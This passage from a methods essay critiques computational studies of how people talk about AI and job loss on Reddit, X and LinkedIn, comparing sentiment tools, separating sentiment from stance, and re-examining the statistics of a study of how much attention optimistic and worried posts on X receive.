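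Some texts will remain ambiguous after all this. For these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of a single figure:

lowest share = clear cases with the frame / all texts

highest share = (clear cases with the frame + ambiguous cases) / all texts

If 600 of 1,000 speeches clearly describe an opportunity and 150 are ambiguous, the true share that describe one is between 60 and 75 percent, provided the clear cases are labeled correctly.

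The main party difference in the parliamentary study would remain even under a harsh version of this test. Suppose a fifth of the speeches in every party family were ambiguous, and the model mislabelled all of them in the way that most exaggerates the difference. Correcting those labels would lower the threat share from about 90 to 70 percent on the radical left and raise it from about 33 to 53 percent on the right, leaving a gap of about 17 points. The difference between government and opposition is much less certain, because Chueri and Törnberg describe it as modest and all their labels come from one model. They could test it by repeating the coding with other models and prompts.

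## Posts by workers and the public on Reddit, LinkedIn and X

Social media posts let researchers study workers who never speak in parliament and whom newspapers seldom quote. In 2025 a Reddit user asked, "Hey people who lost their jobs to AI, what happened?" *Algorithmic anxiety* (2026), a study from the University of Johannesburg, ran 1,454 of the replies through two common sentiment programs. One program classified most of the replies as positive and the other classified most as negative.

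| | VADER (word list) | RoBERTa (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 52.2% | 11.9% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 37.0% |
| Negative | 32.5% | 51.1% |

The study refers to RoBERTa, a variant of the 2018 language model BERT, as BERT. Cohen's kappa between the two programs was 0.24.

### One sentence, two scores

VADER contains a list of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each one from −4 to +4, and VADER uses the average. "Great" is rated 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adds up the ratings in a text after adjusting some of them for word order. "Extremely" strengthens a rated word that follows it, "not" shortly before a rated word reverses and shrinks its rating, and words after "but" count three times as much as words before it.

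One reply in the thread read, "Great news, everyone gets to retrain for jobs that do not exist yet!" Suppose "great" is the only word in it with a rating. In the version of VADER that many researchers use, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues document in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, an exclamation mark adds 0.292, so the total is 3.392. The program then converts this to a score between −1 and 1:

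3.392 / √(3.392² + 15) ≈ 0.66

The Johannesburg researchers counted any score of 0.05 or more as positive, so this reply is well above the threshold. The "not" doesn't affect the score because no rated word follows it. The threshold is so low that a single "okay", rated 0.9, passes it with a score of 0.23. Half of the replies had 73 words or more, and few texts that long contain no rated words, which helps explain why VADER labelled so few replies neutral.

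RoBERTa has no list of ratings. It represents each word as a vector and adjusts that vector repeatedly in light of the other words in the text, so "great" next to "jobs that do not exist" gets a different vector from "great" in a restaurant review. A final step turns the result into a score for each of the three labels, converts the scores to probabilities and picks the most probable label. If the scores for negative, neutral and positive were 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, for example, the probability of negative would be

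e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5 + e^−1.0) ≈ 0.79

These three scores are invented, but RoBERTa did label the reply negative. *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* describes a model of this type that developers trained on about 58 million tweets and then tuned to recognise sentiment. Reddit comments are often much longer than tweets, and the Johannesburg researchers limited the model to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) per comment. So it presumably ignored the ends of the longest replies, some of which exceeded 2,000 words.

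### How much of the gap is irony?

The researchers read the replies that the programs rated most differently and concluded that VADER had scored gallows humour and resignation as positive. They therefore treat RoBERTa's labels as the better measure of what people felt. Their conclusion is convincing for the reply about retraining, but less so for "At least I have more time to update my resume daily", which they say VADER scored as positive because of "more time". In the published code, "more" has no score of its own and only strengthens a rated word after it.

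The figures in the paper also conflict. It reports that VADER rated 659 replies positive that RoBERTa rated negative, but its percentages work out to about 759 positive replies for VADER and 743 negative ones for RoBERTa. If 659 replies were in both groups, the programs could have agreed on at most 406 replies, or 28 percent. That is no better than chance, so kappa would be about 0, not 0.24.

The numbers fit if 659 is how many replies the programs *agreed* on. Observed agreement is then 659 / 1,454 = 0.4532, chance agreement is 0.2848, and

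κ = (0.4532 − 0.2848) / (1 − 0.2848) ≈ 0.24

The researchers may therefore have mistaken the agreements for disagreements. If so, at most about 480 replies, a third of the total, went from positive to negative, and most of the other disagreements involved the neutral label. Irony would then explain less of the gap than the researchers suggest, and the programs' different treatment of neutral texts would explain more. The researchers also say that some people may have had mixed feelings, and that joking may have helped others cope rather than hidden their distress.

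The question invited stories of job loss and gave people whom AI had helped little reason to reply, so neither program's result shows how workers in general feel. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the working population. Some people in the thread had not lost a job, including a chef who expected to be safe for ten years and a teenager who worried they might never become a scientist.

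The researchers learned more by reading the replies, in which they identified seven themes, including betrayal by employers, loss of professional identity and forced use of AI. Their coding questions came partly from existing theories of trust and stress at work, so they were already looking for some of these themes. But the replies contain clear cases of precarity without displacement, which a sentiment score cannot distinguish from layoffs. A graphic designer who still had work said "my job description was rewritten overnight", from creating designs to correcting the software's designs. An engineer reported that employees could be fired for not using an AI tool that was usually wrong.

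### Sentiment is not stance

The summary of *Algorithmic anxiety* describes VADER's result as "a surface level of optimism regarding the use of AI". VADER does not measure optimism about AI, because it scores positive words regardless of what they refer to. For example, one person who had lost a payroll job and gone back to food service felt "so lucky" to have a supportive fiancé. Similarly, 13 percent of replies contained words that a separate emotion dictionary associates with trust, but many of these replies were about broken trust. The anger in the thread was mostly directed at executives and shareholders, not at the technology.

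Emotional tone is often confused with opinion. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) points out that VADER's developers presented it both as a dictionary of emotional tone and as a tool for "opinion mining".

Bestvater and Monroe, in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, measured how often sentiment and stance match. They labelled a sample of tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration, once for wording and once for the author's position:

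| | Positive wording | Negative wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approves of the march** | 13,242 | 3,723 | 16,965 |
| **Opposes the march** | 494 | 2,153 | 2,647 |
| **Total** | 13,736 | 5,876 | 19,612 |

The sentiment of tweets and their stance on the march correlated at only 0.44. Of the tweets with negative wording, 63 percent supported the march, since people who join a protest are usually angry about something. A program that measured sentiment perfectly would have put support at 70 percent, when it was 87 percent.

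Using sentiment as a substitute for stance can also hide differences between groups. In a further sample of 1,500 tweets, conservative users were less likely to approve of the march. The coefficient was −1.87 when people labelled the stance, but only −0.35 when VADER's sentiment score was used instead. Comparing occupations' views of AI by sentiment could underestimate their differences in the same way.

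An obvious objection is that VADER is crude and a better sentiment program would solve the problem. Bestvater and Monroe tested this on 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump. Respondents had said what in American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried, and someone could be proud of the Democrats for opposing Trump. The table gives F1 scores:

| | Predicting sentiment | Predicting stance |
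|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| BERT trained on sentiment | 0.875 | 0.724 |
| BERT trained on stance | 0.741 | 0.854 |

Replacing VADER with BERT improved the measurement of sentiment by 0.21 but of stance by only 0.10. Most of the remaining gap closed when the researchers trained BERT on stance itself. RoBERTa's labels for the Reddit thread may therefore measure mood better than VADER's, but they still do not measure what people thought of AI. Bestvater and Monroe recommend labelling a small set of texts by hand for the exact quantity of interest and training a program on those. *Stay Tuned*, a later article on the same problem, reports that such fine-tuning can improve stance detection, including in generative language models.

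### Other samples from Reddit

In *Framing and Feelings on Social Media*, Ocal and Crowston (2024) found milder views in a different set of Reddit discussions, consisting of 998 post titles about intelligent machines and the future of work and 16,611 comments. They used BERTopic, a topic model that groups texts by overall meaning instead of counting shared words, and two BERT models, one for sentiment and one for emotion. People checked the results. The general attitude was slightly positive, and the most common emotion was curiosity, which fits neither the optimistic nor the precarity framing.

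Ocal and Crowston examined three subframes in detail: general effects on society, who performs which tasks, and loss of jobs. The second includes both augmentation, a common part of the optimistic package, and the replacement of workers by machines, so the subframes are divided more by subject than by outlook. They accept this because they think people can share a frame and still disagree. The journal's reference number suggests that they submitted the paper in January 2023, so most of the posts probably come from people with little or no experience of ChatGPT, and few from people who had lost work to a chatbot.

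The preprint *AI as a threat?* (2025) draws on discussions from 2009 to 2024 in 72 Reddit forums for particular occupations, from actuaries to firefighters. Many members worried about losing their jobs, but they also increasingly used AI at work and stressed that it made them more productive. Worry was less common in occupations that rely on mathematics and problem-solving, and people in occupations centred on teaching and selling discussed uses of AI more.

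The study also used the synthetic control method to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release, and found that the release changed how people talked about AI. This method compares the affected case after an event with a weighted mix of less affected cases that had followed a similar path before it.

Enthusiasm in these forums grew without displacing concern, which fits the Belgian survey by Dries and colleagues. Unlike the survey, the forums do not show whether the same people feel both. A forum with 500 enthusiastic members and 500 worried ones would look the same as one with 1,000 members who each feel both. The forums also leave out people whose occupation has no active forum, and probably include students and job seekers who do not yet work in the field.

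### Counting workers' anecdotes

Researchers at Princeton University looked for experiences instead of attitudes. Rao, Zhou and colleagues, in *ECHO*, searched more than 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments in 20 Reddit forums from December 2022 to July 2024. The team includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil placed in the patient camp. They used a language model to extract and sort anecdotes about AI and work, and experts helped to identify themes and choose quotations. They ended up with 3,137 anecdotes, about one for every 20,000 posts and comments:

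| | Job displacement | Career transition | AI-enhanced work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative workers | 773 (63%) | 119 (10%) | 330 (27%) | 1,222 |
| Professionals | 589 (40%) | 389 (27%) | 482 (33%) | 1,460 |
| Educators | 63 (14%) | 60 (13%) | 332 (73%) | 455 |
| All | 1,425 (45%) | 568 (18%) | 1,144 (36%) | 3,137 |

Displacement is the largest category overall only because of the forums the team chose. Eleven of the 20 were for creative workers and two were for educators. If the three groups counted equally, AI-enhanced work would be the largest category at 44 percent, with displacement at 39 percent.

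The professionals were lawyers, paralegals, doctors, nurses and software engineers, so the sample has no forums for drivers, shop assistants, factory workers or call-centre staff. The team prepared this material for a European Union consultation to draw attention to labour-market risks. They looked for examples of particular effects, and the table does not show how common those effects are.

The categories also don't cover jobs that have become worse. The designer who now corrects a program's drafts described the change as a loss, but has not lost a job or changed careers. A coder would probably classify the story as AI-enhanced work, the category closest to the optimistic package.

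### Who talked about ChatGPT on Twitter

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of ordinary users, covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users, from the program's release on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. The researchers tried several ready-made sentiment programs, but none agreed well enough with human labels, so they used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to label each tweet as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards ChatGPT and its impact. The model's labels agreed with those of one researcher at a kappa of 0.78. Three people who independently labelled an earlier sample reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, so people also found some tweets hard to label.

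About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral, 31 percent positive and 18 percent negative. The researchers used the same model to match users' profile descriptions to occupations in O\*NET, an American database that rates the skills each occupation requires. It found matches for 493,946 users, fewer than a third.

- **Mathematics:** users in occupations that need more mathematics posted more positive tweets and fewer negative ones. Each extra unit of skill raised the odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet by about 9 percent.
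- **Writing:** each extra unit lowered those odds by about 10 percent, and people in writing occupations joined the conversation later.
- **Programming:** people in programming occupations joined earlier.

The pattern fits economic self-interest, since ChatGPT produces text and so competes most directly with writers. But when one user described making a children's book with AI in December 2022, writers, editors and art directors objected partly on grounds of ethics and artistic integrity. The researchers labelled stance towards ChatGPT, not views on employment, so objections to copying and fears of unemployment both count as negative.

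The conversation became more critical over the two months, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute mainly to newcomers. Suppose 1,000 early users post, 40 percent of them favourably, and another 1,000 then join, of whom 20 percent are favourable. The overall share falls to 30 percent although nobody has changed their mind. The researchers found that users who joined later were less positive on average. This shows that newcomers contributed to the change, but researchers would have to follow the early users' tweets from week to week to learn whether those users kept their opinions.

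Twitter's users included many programmers, managers and designers but few manual workers. The results for occupations exclude people whose profiles do not mention a job, and many of them may have recently lost one.

### Data scientists on LinkedIn

People on LinkedIn usually post under their own names, to an audience that includes employers and colleagues. *Technological optimism or automation anxiety?* (2025), a master's thesis, studied 784 LinkedIn posts about whether AI will replace data scientists. It combined the topic model LDA with zero-shot sentiment analysis, in which a language model applies labels without labelled examples for the task. Most posts described AI as augmenting data scientists and pushing them to learn new skills, while a few expressed fear of layoffs.

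The thesis is a small student project on one occupation, and its title already contains the two categories. It usefully describes how data scientists talk on LinkedIn, but it is weak evidence of what they believe. People looking for work have good reason not to tell recruiters that AI could do their work, and those who have left the profession may no longer post about it.

Most people on Reddit use pseudonyms, which makes it easier to post stories that might put off a future employer. One of the most popular replies in the Johannesburg thread, with 10,861 upvotes, came from a former data scientist who had worked in the field for 13 years and had advised against a method that Microsoft's Copilot recommended. The manager sided with Copilot and laid off the whole data team a few weeks later.

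### Platform, people or program?

These studies cannot establish that LinkedIn is optimistic, Reddit anxious and X somewhere in between. In the Johannesburg thread, the share of positive replies fell by 40 percentage points when the researchers changed only the program that classified them, so differences between studies that used different programs could easily come from the programs. The choice of texts also varied. Of the two Reddit studies that measured sentiment, one used replies to a question about losing a job and the other used discussions about the future of work, so a difference in mood is unsurprising even on the same platform.

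Results also depend on whose posts are sampled. Even with one method on one platform, the Princeton researchers found that the share of anecdotes about displacement ranged from 14 percent among educators to 63 percent among creative workers. Some of that range may reflect which stories each forum encourages, but the tweets about ChatGPT also differed by occupation.

Self-presentation could explain the optimism on LinkedIn, but so could occupation. Data scientists use a lot of mathematics, and people in mathematical occupations were less worried on Reddit and more favourable to ChatGPT on Twitter, so data scientists might be just as optimistic under a pseudonym. The laid-off data scientist's story does not show which explanation is right, because the thread asked for that kind of story.

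A fair test would compare data scientists' posts on LinkedIn with posts from the same months in a Reddit forum for data scientists. Coders would use one codebook and would not know which platform each post came from. If the LinkedIn posts were still much more optimistic, self-presentation would be a likelier explanation, though different data scientists may use the two sites. To rule that out, researchers would need volunteers who post on both and agree to link their accounts. Few studies compare two platforms using the same method, although the study of named commentators on X includes a replication on Reddit.

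## A comparison of twenty commentators on X

Joy Bose's *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) compares named people instead of platforms. Bose chose ten "capital" accounts, whose dominant tone was optimism, and ten "labour" accounts, whose dominant tone was precarity, and asked which group's posts received more attention. In *ai layoff discourse amplification*, the notes to the study's public data, Bose (writing as joyboseroy) defines the capital accounts as "framing AI as opportunity/transformation" and the labour accounts as "framing AI as displacement/threat". The labour definition fits job loss better than insecurity among people who keep their jobs.

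Bose collected the posts between 20 and 27 May 2026 and gave each an amplification score, a weighted total of its likes, reposts, quotes and replies in which a repost counts double and a quote one and a half times. The keyword study gathered posts that contained certain words, the account study gathered posts by the chosen people, and the combined study used both methods. A ratio above 1 in the table means that capital posts received more amplification:

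| | Posts | Ratio of means | Ratio of medians | p-value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword study | 392 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.891 | 0.031 |
| Account study | 96 | 3.12 | 6.73 | 0.000003 | 0.555 |
| Account study, corrected for followers | 96 | 2.69 | not given | 0.000009 | 0.491 |
| Combined study | 763 | 4.18 | 10.77 | below 0.000001 | 0.299 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group means, measured in standard deviations. In the account study, the median capital post scored 1,483 points and the median labour post scored 220.

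### The premise and its sources

Bose starts from the premise that computational studies have identified two incompatible framings of AI and work. Bose cites two sources for this claim, but neither is about those framings.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and compared the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The personalised feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users also said they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The researchers classified tweets by emotion and political leaning, but not by their claims about AI or work.

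The other source, CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising, but experts say layoffs are only part* (2026), is a news report on layoffs and weak hiring, with no analysis of how people discuss them on social media. Some of the people in it fit neither package well. Andrew Tran, a designer whom Meta had just laid off, thought companies should retrain workers "instead of throwing them to the curb". But he did not believe AI had directly replaced his job, and he hoped to find an employer that used AI "intentionally". Bose also cites the report for a figure of 700,000 AI-linked job cuts, but the report gives nearly 50,000 for 2026, out of roughly 300,000 announced job cuts of all kinds.

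A study of press coverage would have been more relevant. *Mapping the relationship between journalistic discourse, tech industry layoffs and artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that reporting on the Big Tech layoffs of 2023 and 2024 presented AI as both a positive and a negative factor. This doesn't support the idea that the two framings are incompatible.

The premise could still be partly right. In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, diagnoses of threat tended to come with calls for regulation, and diagnoses of opportunity with calls for investment. But Bose's study cannot add to this evidence, because Bose assigned each account to a package before collecting its posts and did not classify the posts. Bose acknowledges that the stored text, which stopped after 100 characters, was too short to classify reliably. One of the search terms was "model", so an executive's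 announcement of a new AI model could count as capital discourse even if it never mentioned work.

### Keyword search and named accounts

Bose concludes that keyword search failed and that researchers should sample named accounts instead. Bose argues that words such as "AI" and "layoffs" also appear in news feeds, spam, jokes and technical discussions, and that these irrelevant posts hide the difference between the groups.

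This could well have happened. Suppose relevant capital posts average 300 points, while relevant labour posts and the irrelevant posts in both groups average 100. If 90 percent of the posts in each group are irrelevant, the capital average is 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 100 = 120 points and the labour average is still 100, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to 1.2. Bose cites an estimate that up to 90 percent of the messages that keyword filters catch during major events are noise, but the paper's reference list omits the 2021 study behind that estimate.

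However, Bose did not measure how many of the 392 posts were irrelevant. The main evidence that the keyword study failed is that it found no difference. This is circular, because a sound method would also find no difference if there were none. Perhaps hopeful and fearful posts by people in general receive similar attention, and the account study measured how well known its accounts were. The medians in the keyword study even favoured the other side, with the median labour post scoring about 1.75 times as high as the median capital post. Coders could estimate the share of irrelevant posts by reading a random sample and recording which ones were about AI and work.

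Bose supports the criticism of keywords with another mistaken citation. The paper cites *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches for social science* (Green, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) as showing that comparison with a reference corpus extracts keywords from social media posts more reliably than language models do. Green and colleagues actually compared two tools for finding research data sets and did not study social media posts. For 131 common search terms, the language-model tool returned a median of 30 data sets, compared with 7 for the keyword tool. This suggests that keyword search can miss relevant material.

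An advantage of sampling named accounts is that the researcher knows who is speaking. The sample will also include a journalist who writes about layoffs without using any of the expected words. But the account-based posts were still noisy. Bose's check found false matches, such as "modelling" for "model" and the username "bearlyai" for "ai", and 19.8 percent of the posts were reposts of other messages. Another problem is that the accounts are, by Bose's description, a convenience sample of well-known English-language commentators.

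Bose argues that the finding grows stronger in the combined study. The ratio does rise, from 3.12 to 4.18, but Cohen's d falls from 0.555 to 0.299. Pooling the two methods can also raise the ratio without any new difference between capital and labour posts. Take these invented averages:

| | Capital | Labour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from named accounts | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Posts from keyword search | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
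| Pooled sample | 1,550 | 325 | 4.8 |

In this example, the pooled ratio is higher than either separate ratio because half of the capital posts, but only a quarter of the labour posts, come from famous people's named accounts. Whether this happened in Bose's data depends on the share of each group's posts that came from such accounts. The two smaller samples contain 392 and 96 posts, or 488 in total, so at least 275 posts in the combined study were in neither. Whether or not it happened, a sample that includes the account-based posts cannot independently confirm the account study.

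### The correction for followers

In the account study, capital posts came from accounts with, on average, 9.31 times as many followers as those behind labour posts. To test whether this explained the difference in attention, Bose divided each post's amplification by the logarithm of its author's follower count. The ratio fell only from 3.12 to 2.69, and Bose calls the corrected figure the paper's most important result.

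The ratio could hardly have fallen further, because logarithms compress large numbers. The average labour following was about 725,000, so the average capital following was about 6.75 million. Their natural logarithms, 13.49 and 15.72, differ by only about 17 percent, although the followings differ ninefold. Dividing 3.12 by 1.17 gives about 2.7, almost exactly Bose's result.

A logarithmic correction assumes that followers matter very little. An account with a million followers would need to receive only twice as much engagement as one with a thousand to come out even, since log 1,000,000 is twice log 1,000. Bose could instead have divided by the number of followers, which assumes that ten times the followers should bring ten times the engagement. Dividing by the square root is a compromise between the two. The table estimates what each correction would leave of the gap, using the average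 followings:

| Measure in the account study | Uncorrected | Divided by logarithm | Divided by square root | Divided by followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 3.12 | 2.68 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Ratio of medians | 6.73 | 5.78 | 2.21 | 0.72 |
| Ratio of geometric means | 13.85 | 11.89 | 4.54 | 1.49 |

Dividing by the square root of the number of followers removes capital's advantage in mean amplification, and dividing by the number of followers gives labour a threefold advantage. The median also favours labour after the second correction. Only the geometric mean favours capital in every column. It gives less weight to a few very popular posts and more to posts that almost nobody noticed, and it comes from a regression Bose ran on the logarithm of amplification.

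The data do not show which correction is right. To find out, a researcher would need to estimate how quickly engagement grows with follower count among people who say similar things, using many accounts of different sizes in both groups.

### Who was measured

The follower counts also suggest that the account study covered far fewer than twenty people. The average labour following of 725,000 equals that of the largest labour account Bose lists, which on these figures is possible only if every labour post in the calculation came from that account. It must be the business writer Trung Phan's, the only labour account with more than 300,000 followers. By the same reasoning, the capital average implies that about 80 percent of the capital posts came from a single account.

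This is an inference from the published numbers, which missing data could also explain. If Bose had follower counts for only some of the labour accounts, the average would leave out posts by the others. Bose reports that several accounts returned no posts, because their owners had not posted recently or because X limited the number of requests. The joyboseroy data include a file with the account behind each of the 763 posts, so counting the accounts would show how many people each group actually contains.

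Bose anticipated the objection that the study compares celebrities with little-known accounts, and repeated the comparison using only accounts with more than 300,000 followers. These were Sam Altman and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, on the capital side and only Phan on the labour side. Bose calls the result illustrative because so few labour accounts were that large. If Phan wrote all the labour posts in the main comparison, this check compares mostly the same posts and is not a separate test.

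The number of people also matters for the p-values, which treat each post as an independent observation. Posts by one person share an audience, a style and favourite subjects, so the fortieth post by Altman provides less information about capital accounts in general than the first post by someone else would. A stricter test would give each account one average score and calculate how often a random division of the accounts would separate the two groups at least as well as Bose's labels do. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten accounts out of twenty, so even if every capital account had outscored every labour account, the p-value could not have been lower than 1 / 184,756, or about 0.000005, which is higher than Bose's figure of 0.000003. With one labour account and two capital accounts, there are only three ways to divide them, so the p-value could not be lower than one third.

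### The regression

Bose also used a regression to separate the effect of group from that of follower count. With only the group label in the model, capital posts received 13.85 times as much amplification as labour posts. When Bose added the logarithm of follower count, the p-value for the group label rose to 0.056, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Bose reports this and attributes it to collinearity, meaning that group and follower count are so closely related in the sample that the regression cannot separate their effects. Bose therefore prefers the logarithmic correction. But that correction avoids the problem only by assuming how much follower count matters, which is what the regression was meant to estimate.

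The coefficients are more worrying than the p-value of 0.056. In the larger model, the coefficient for the group rises from 2.628 to 7.478, which implies that a capital post would receive about 1,770 times as much amplification as a labour post by someone with the same number of followers. The coefficient for followers is −2.185, which implies that doubling an account's following would reduce its amplification by 78 percent. Neither estimate is believable, but both would make more sense if one account supplied all the labour posts. The effect of followers would then come entirely from differences among the capital accounts, where a larger account may have had a less popular week than a smaller one.

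The coefficients also provide a second check on how many people were in the sample. In a regression of this kind, the change in the group coefficient equals the follower coefficient multiplied by the difference between the groups' average log followings, with the sign reversed. That difference is therefore

(7.478 − 2.628) / 2.185 ≈ 2.22

which corresponds to a ratio of about 9.2 between the geometric means. The ratio of the ordinary means is 9.31. In a mixed group, the two kinds of mean would differ widely. If half the posts came from an account with 725,000 followers and half from one with 25,000, for example, the ordinary mean would be 375,000 and the geometric mean about 135,000. The close match between 9.2 and 9.31 suggests that follower counts varied little within either group, unless they varied by similar amounts in both. This fits a sample in which one account dominates each side.

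### The test on Reddit

Bose repeated the comparison with 647 posts from ten Reddit forums. Five forums, including r/MachineLearning, r/OpenAI and r/singularity, represented capital, and five, including r/layoffs, r/antiwork and r/recruitinghell, represented labour. The amplification score combined votes, comments and crossposts. Capital posts averaged 6,424 points and labour posts 6,535, a ratio of 0.98 with a p-value of 0.997. Dividing the scores by the logarithm of each forum's subscriber count changed the ratio to 0.93. The median score for capital posts was 1.67 times that for labour posts, or 1.52 times after adjusting for subscribers, but Bose found no statistically significant difference.

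Forum membership was a poor guide to a post's content. Although Bose filtered the posts by keyword for AI and layoffs, the published capital posts include a home-made program for cleaning up images, an AI-generated picture of a cow from twelve years ago and complaints about conference reviewers. Others are hostile to AI companies. One of the most popular is titled "'AI vs Creativity' from a pro-AI greedy corpo", and another concerns a bill that would let people sue over explicit images made by the chatbot Grok. The sample also consists of each forum's top posts of the past year, so it excludes posts that attracted little attention, which might have differed more between the groups.

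Bose suggests three explanations for the result: Reddit spreads posts through votes within communities, a forum is a coarser unit than a person, and X's algorithm may favour large accounts. In the limitations section, Bose leaves open whether the platforms really differ, but in the conclusion treats the asymmetry as specific to X's "amplification architecture". The Reddit test cannot support that conclusion, because Bose changed the platform, the unit and the period together. Bose also interprets the two null results differently, treating the one on X as a failure of the method and the one on Reddit, at least in the conclusion, as a discovery about the platform.

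### Attention, algorithms and agreement

The amplification score counts reactions to a post, so it depends on both how many people saw the post and what they thought of it. Bose nevertheless writes that the platform "systematically amplifies" the account that justifies layoffs. To isolate the algorithm's role, researchers have to compare the posts it showed with those it could have shown. Milli and colleagues did this by using the chronological feed as a baseline. They point out that studies which ignore whom users follow cannot separate the algorithm's choices from the users' own. Millions of people follow Altman, and many of them would see his posts even in a chronological feed.

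In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They recorded which posts from the accounts each user followed were selected by X for that user's "For You" feed, and used a language model to label the values the posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selections from those accounts slightly favored values unlike the user's, with a correlation of −0.15. Nobody has yet applied this method to optimistic and precarity posts about work, so Bose's explanation remains untested.

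The study by Epstein and colleagues also shows why adding up different kinds of reaction is risky. People mostly liked and reposted messages that expressed their own values, but their replies did not follow this pattern (the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). These estimates are rough, since only about 65 of the 961 recorded reactions were replies, but they fit the common experience that people often reply to object. In Bose's data, capital posts received about 23 times as many replies as labour posts. If a laid-off engineer replies to Altman to say he is wrong, the reply raises the optimistic side's score. It may also help Altman's post spread, because X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

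Reposts are closer to what most people mean by amplification, and Bose's figures imply that the two groups received about the same number of them. Bose recalculated the combined study's ratio with nine sets of weights and found that it stayed between 3.70 and 4.85. This answers the objection that the result depends on the exact weights for reposts and quotes. But the ratio fell steadily as reposts were given more weight. With quotes weighted at 1.5, it was 4.803 when reposts were weighted at 1.5, 4.178 at 2 and 3.731 at 2.5.

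It is possible to work backwards from these ratios. Let the average labour score at the main weights be 1, so that the average capital score is 4.178, and let L and C be the average number of reposts in each group on the same scale. Then

(4.178 − 0.5C) / (1 − 0.5L) = 4.803

(4.178 + 0.5C) / (1 + 0.5L) = 3.731

The solution is L ≈ 0.33 and C ≈ 0.34, so the average capital post received only about 4 percent more reposts than the average labour post. Almost all of the difference in the combined study came from likes, quotes and replies. However, some posts in the sample were themselves reposts, and X may have given them the original message's repost count, which would inflate the figures for whichever group contained more of them.

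Bose's raw comparison still has some value for finding out which voices are loudest on X. In one week of May 2026, posts by a few technology leaders attracted several times as much engagement as posts by at least one prominent commentator on the labour side. The leaders have more followers, but a large following is part of being loud. Bose also writes that policymakers who use X will encounter a discussion dominated by optimism, which an average per post cannot show. A hundred worried posts with 200 reactions each attract more reactions in total than ten hopeful posts with 1,500 each. The sample also excludes workers whose posts nobody reacted to, and Bose notes that it contains no voices from India or the rest of the Global South.

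Bose proposes a larger study with at least 500 posts per group and accounts matched by follower count. Comparing posts by the same person would better separate the effect of optimism from the effect of who is posting. Amodei and Altman have both sounded hopeful in some months and worried in others, and each has roughly the same followers from one week to the next. If coders classified the full text of such posts without seeing the reaction counts, researchers could test whether a person's optimistic posts attract more attention than their worried ones.

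## Labelling the dominant tone of one commentator

To compare one person's hopeful and worried posts, coders first have to classify each post. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* went further and gave each person a single label for dominant tone, either capital (optimistic) or labour (precarity). Many posts fit both labels or neither. A person's label also depends on choices such as which months to read and how to combine the posts.

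### Difficulties within one post

Some writers forecast sweeping automation without condemning it. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, according to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*. In the quoted words, he neither mentions layoffs nor judges the change. One coder may infer mass unemployment and choose precarity, while another may read the prediction as praise for a product and choose optimism. A more explicit forecast can be just as hard to label. The invented post "By 2030 one accountant will do the work of ten" could come from a worried accountant, a client hoping for lower fees or an economist with no preference. Coders have less to guess if the codebook has separate questions for what the writer expects and whether the writer welcomes it.

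Irony is harder to spot when part of the post is missing. Another invented example is "Thrilled to share that AI has freed me and my whole team up for exciting new challenges, starting with our unemployment claims." Bose's 100-character limit would cut it off at "starting wi", removing the joke and leaving what reads like a company announcement.

Cutting text off can also change the meaning of sincere sentences. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans writes that AI, like earlier big technologies, "is bound to destroy some jobs and create others". If Evans had posted that whole sentence on X, the stored text would have stopped at "destroy some job", omitting the point about creating jobs.

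Links create a similar problem. On the home page of his site, Evans introduces the same essay in a few lines, where he calls it "mostly impossible" to measure how exposed each job is to AI. The introduction leaves out the essay's point that the number of accountants kept rising during a century of automation. A coder who read only the introduction would probably choose neither package, but one who read the essay would have some reason to choose optimism.

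The second post in a thread may reverse the meaning of the first. For example, a thread might open with "AI will take half the jobs in this office" and continue "is what our director told us in 2023. We have hired six people since." Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, cite earlier research in which using whole threads, or a user's posting history, brought social media measurements close to opinion poll results. However, a coder who has just read twenty gloomy posts by one user will tend to find the next one gloomy too.

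People repost messages to endorse them, mock them or pass on news, and a repost without comment does not show which. Long quotations can be ambiguous in the same way. In a blog entry of 23 March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage by David Abram, who argues that language models cannot decide what software should exist. The passage is primarily evidence of Abram's opinion, although readers might naturally assume that Willison agrees.

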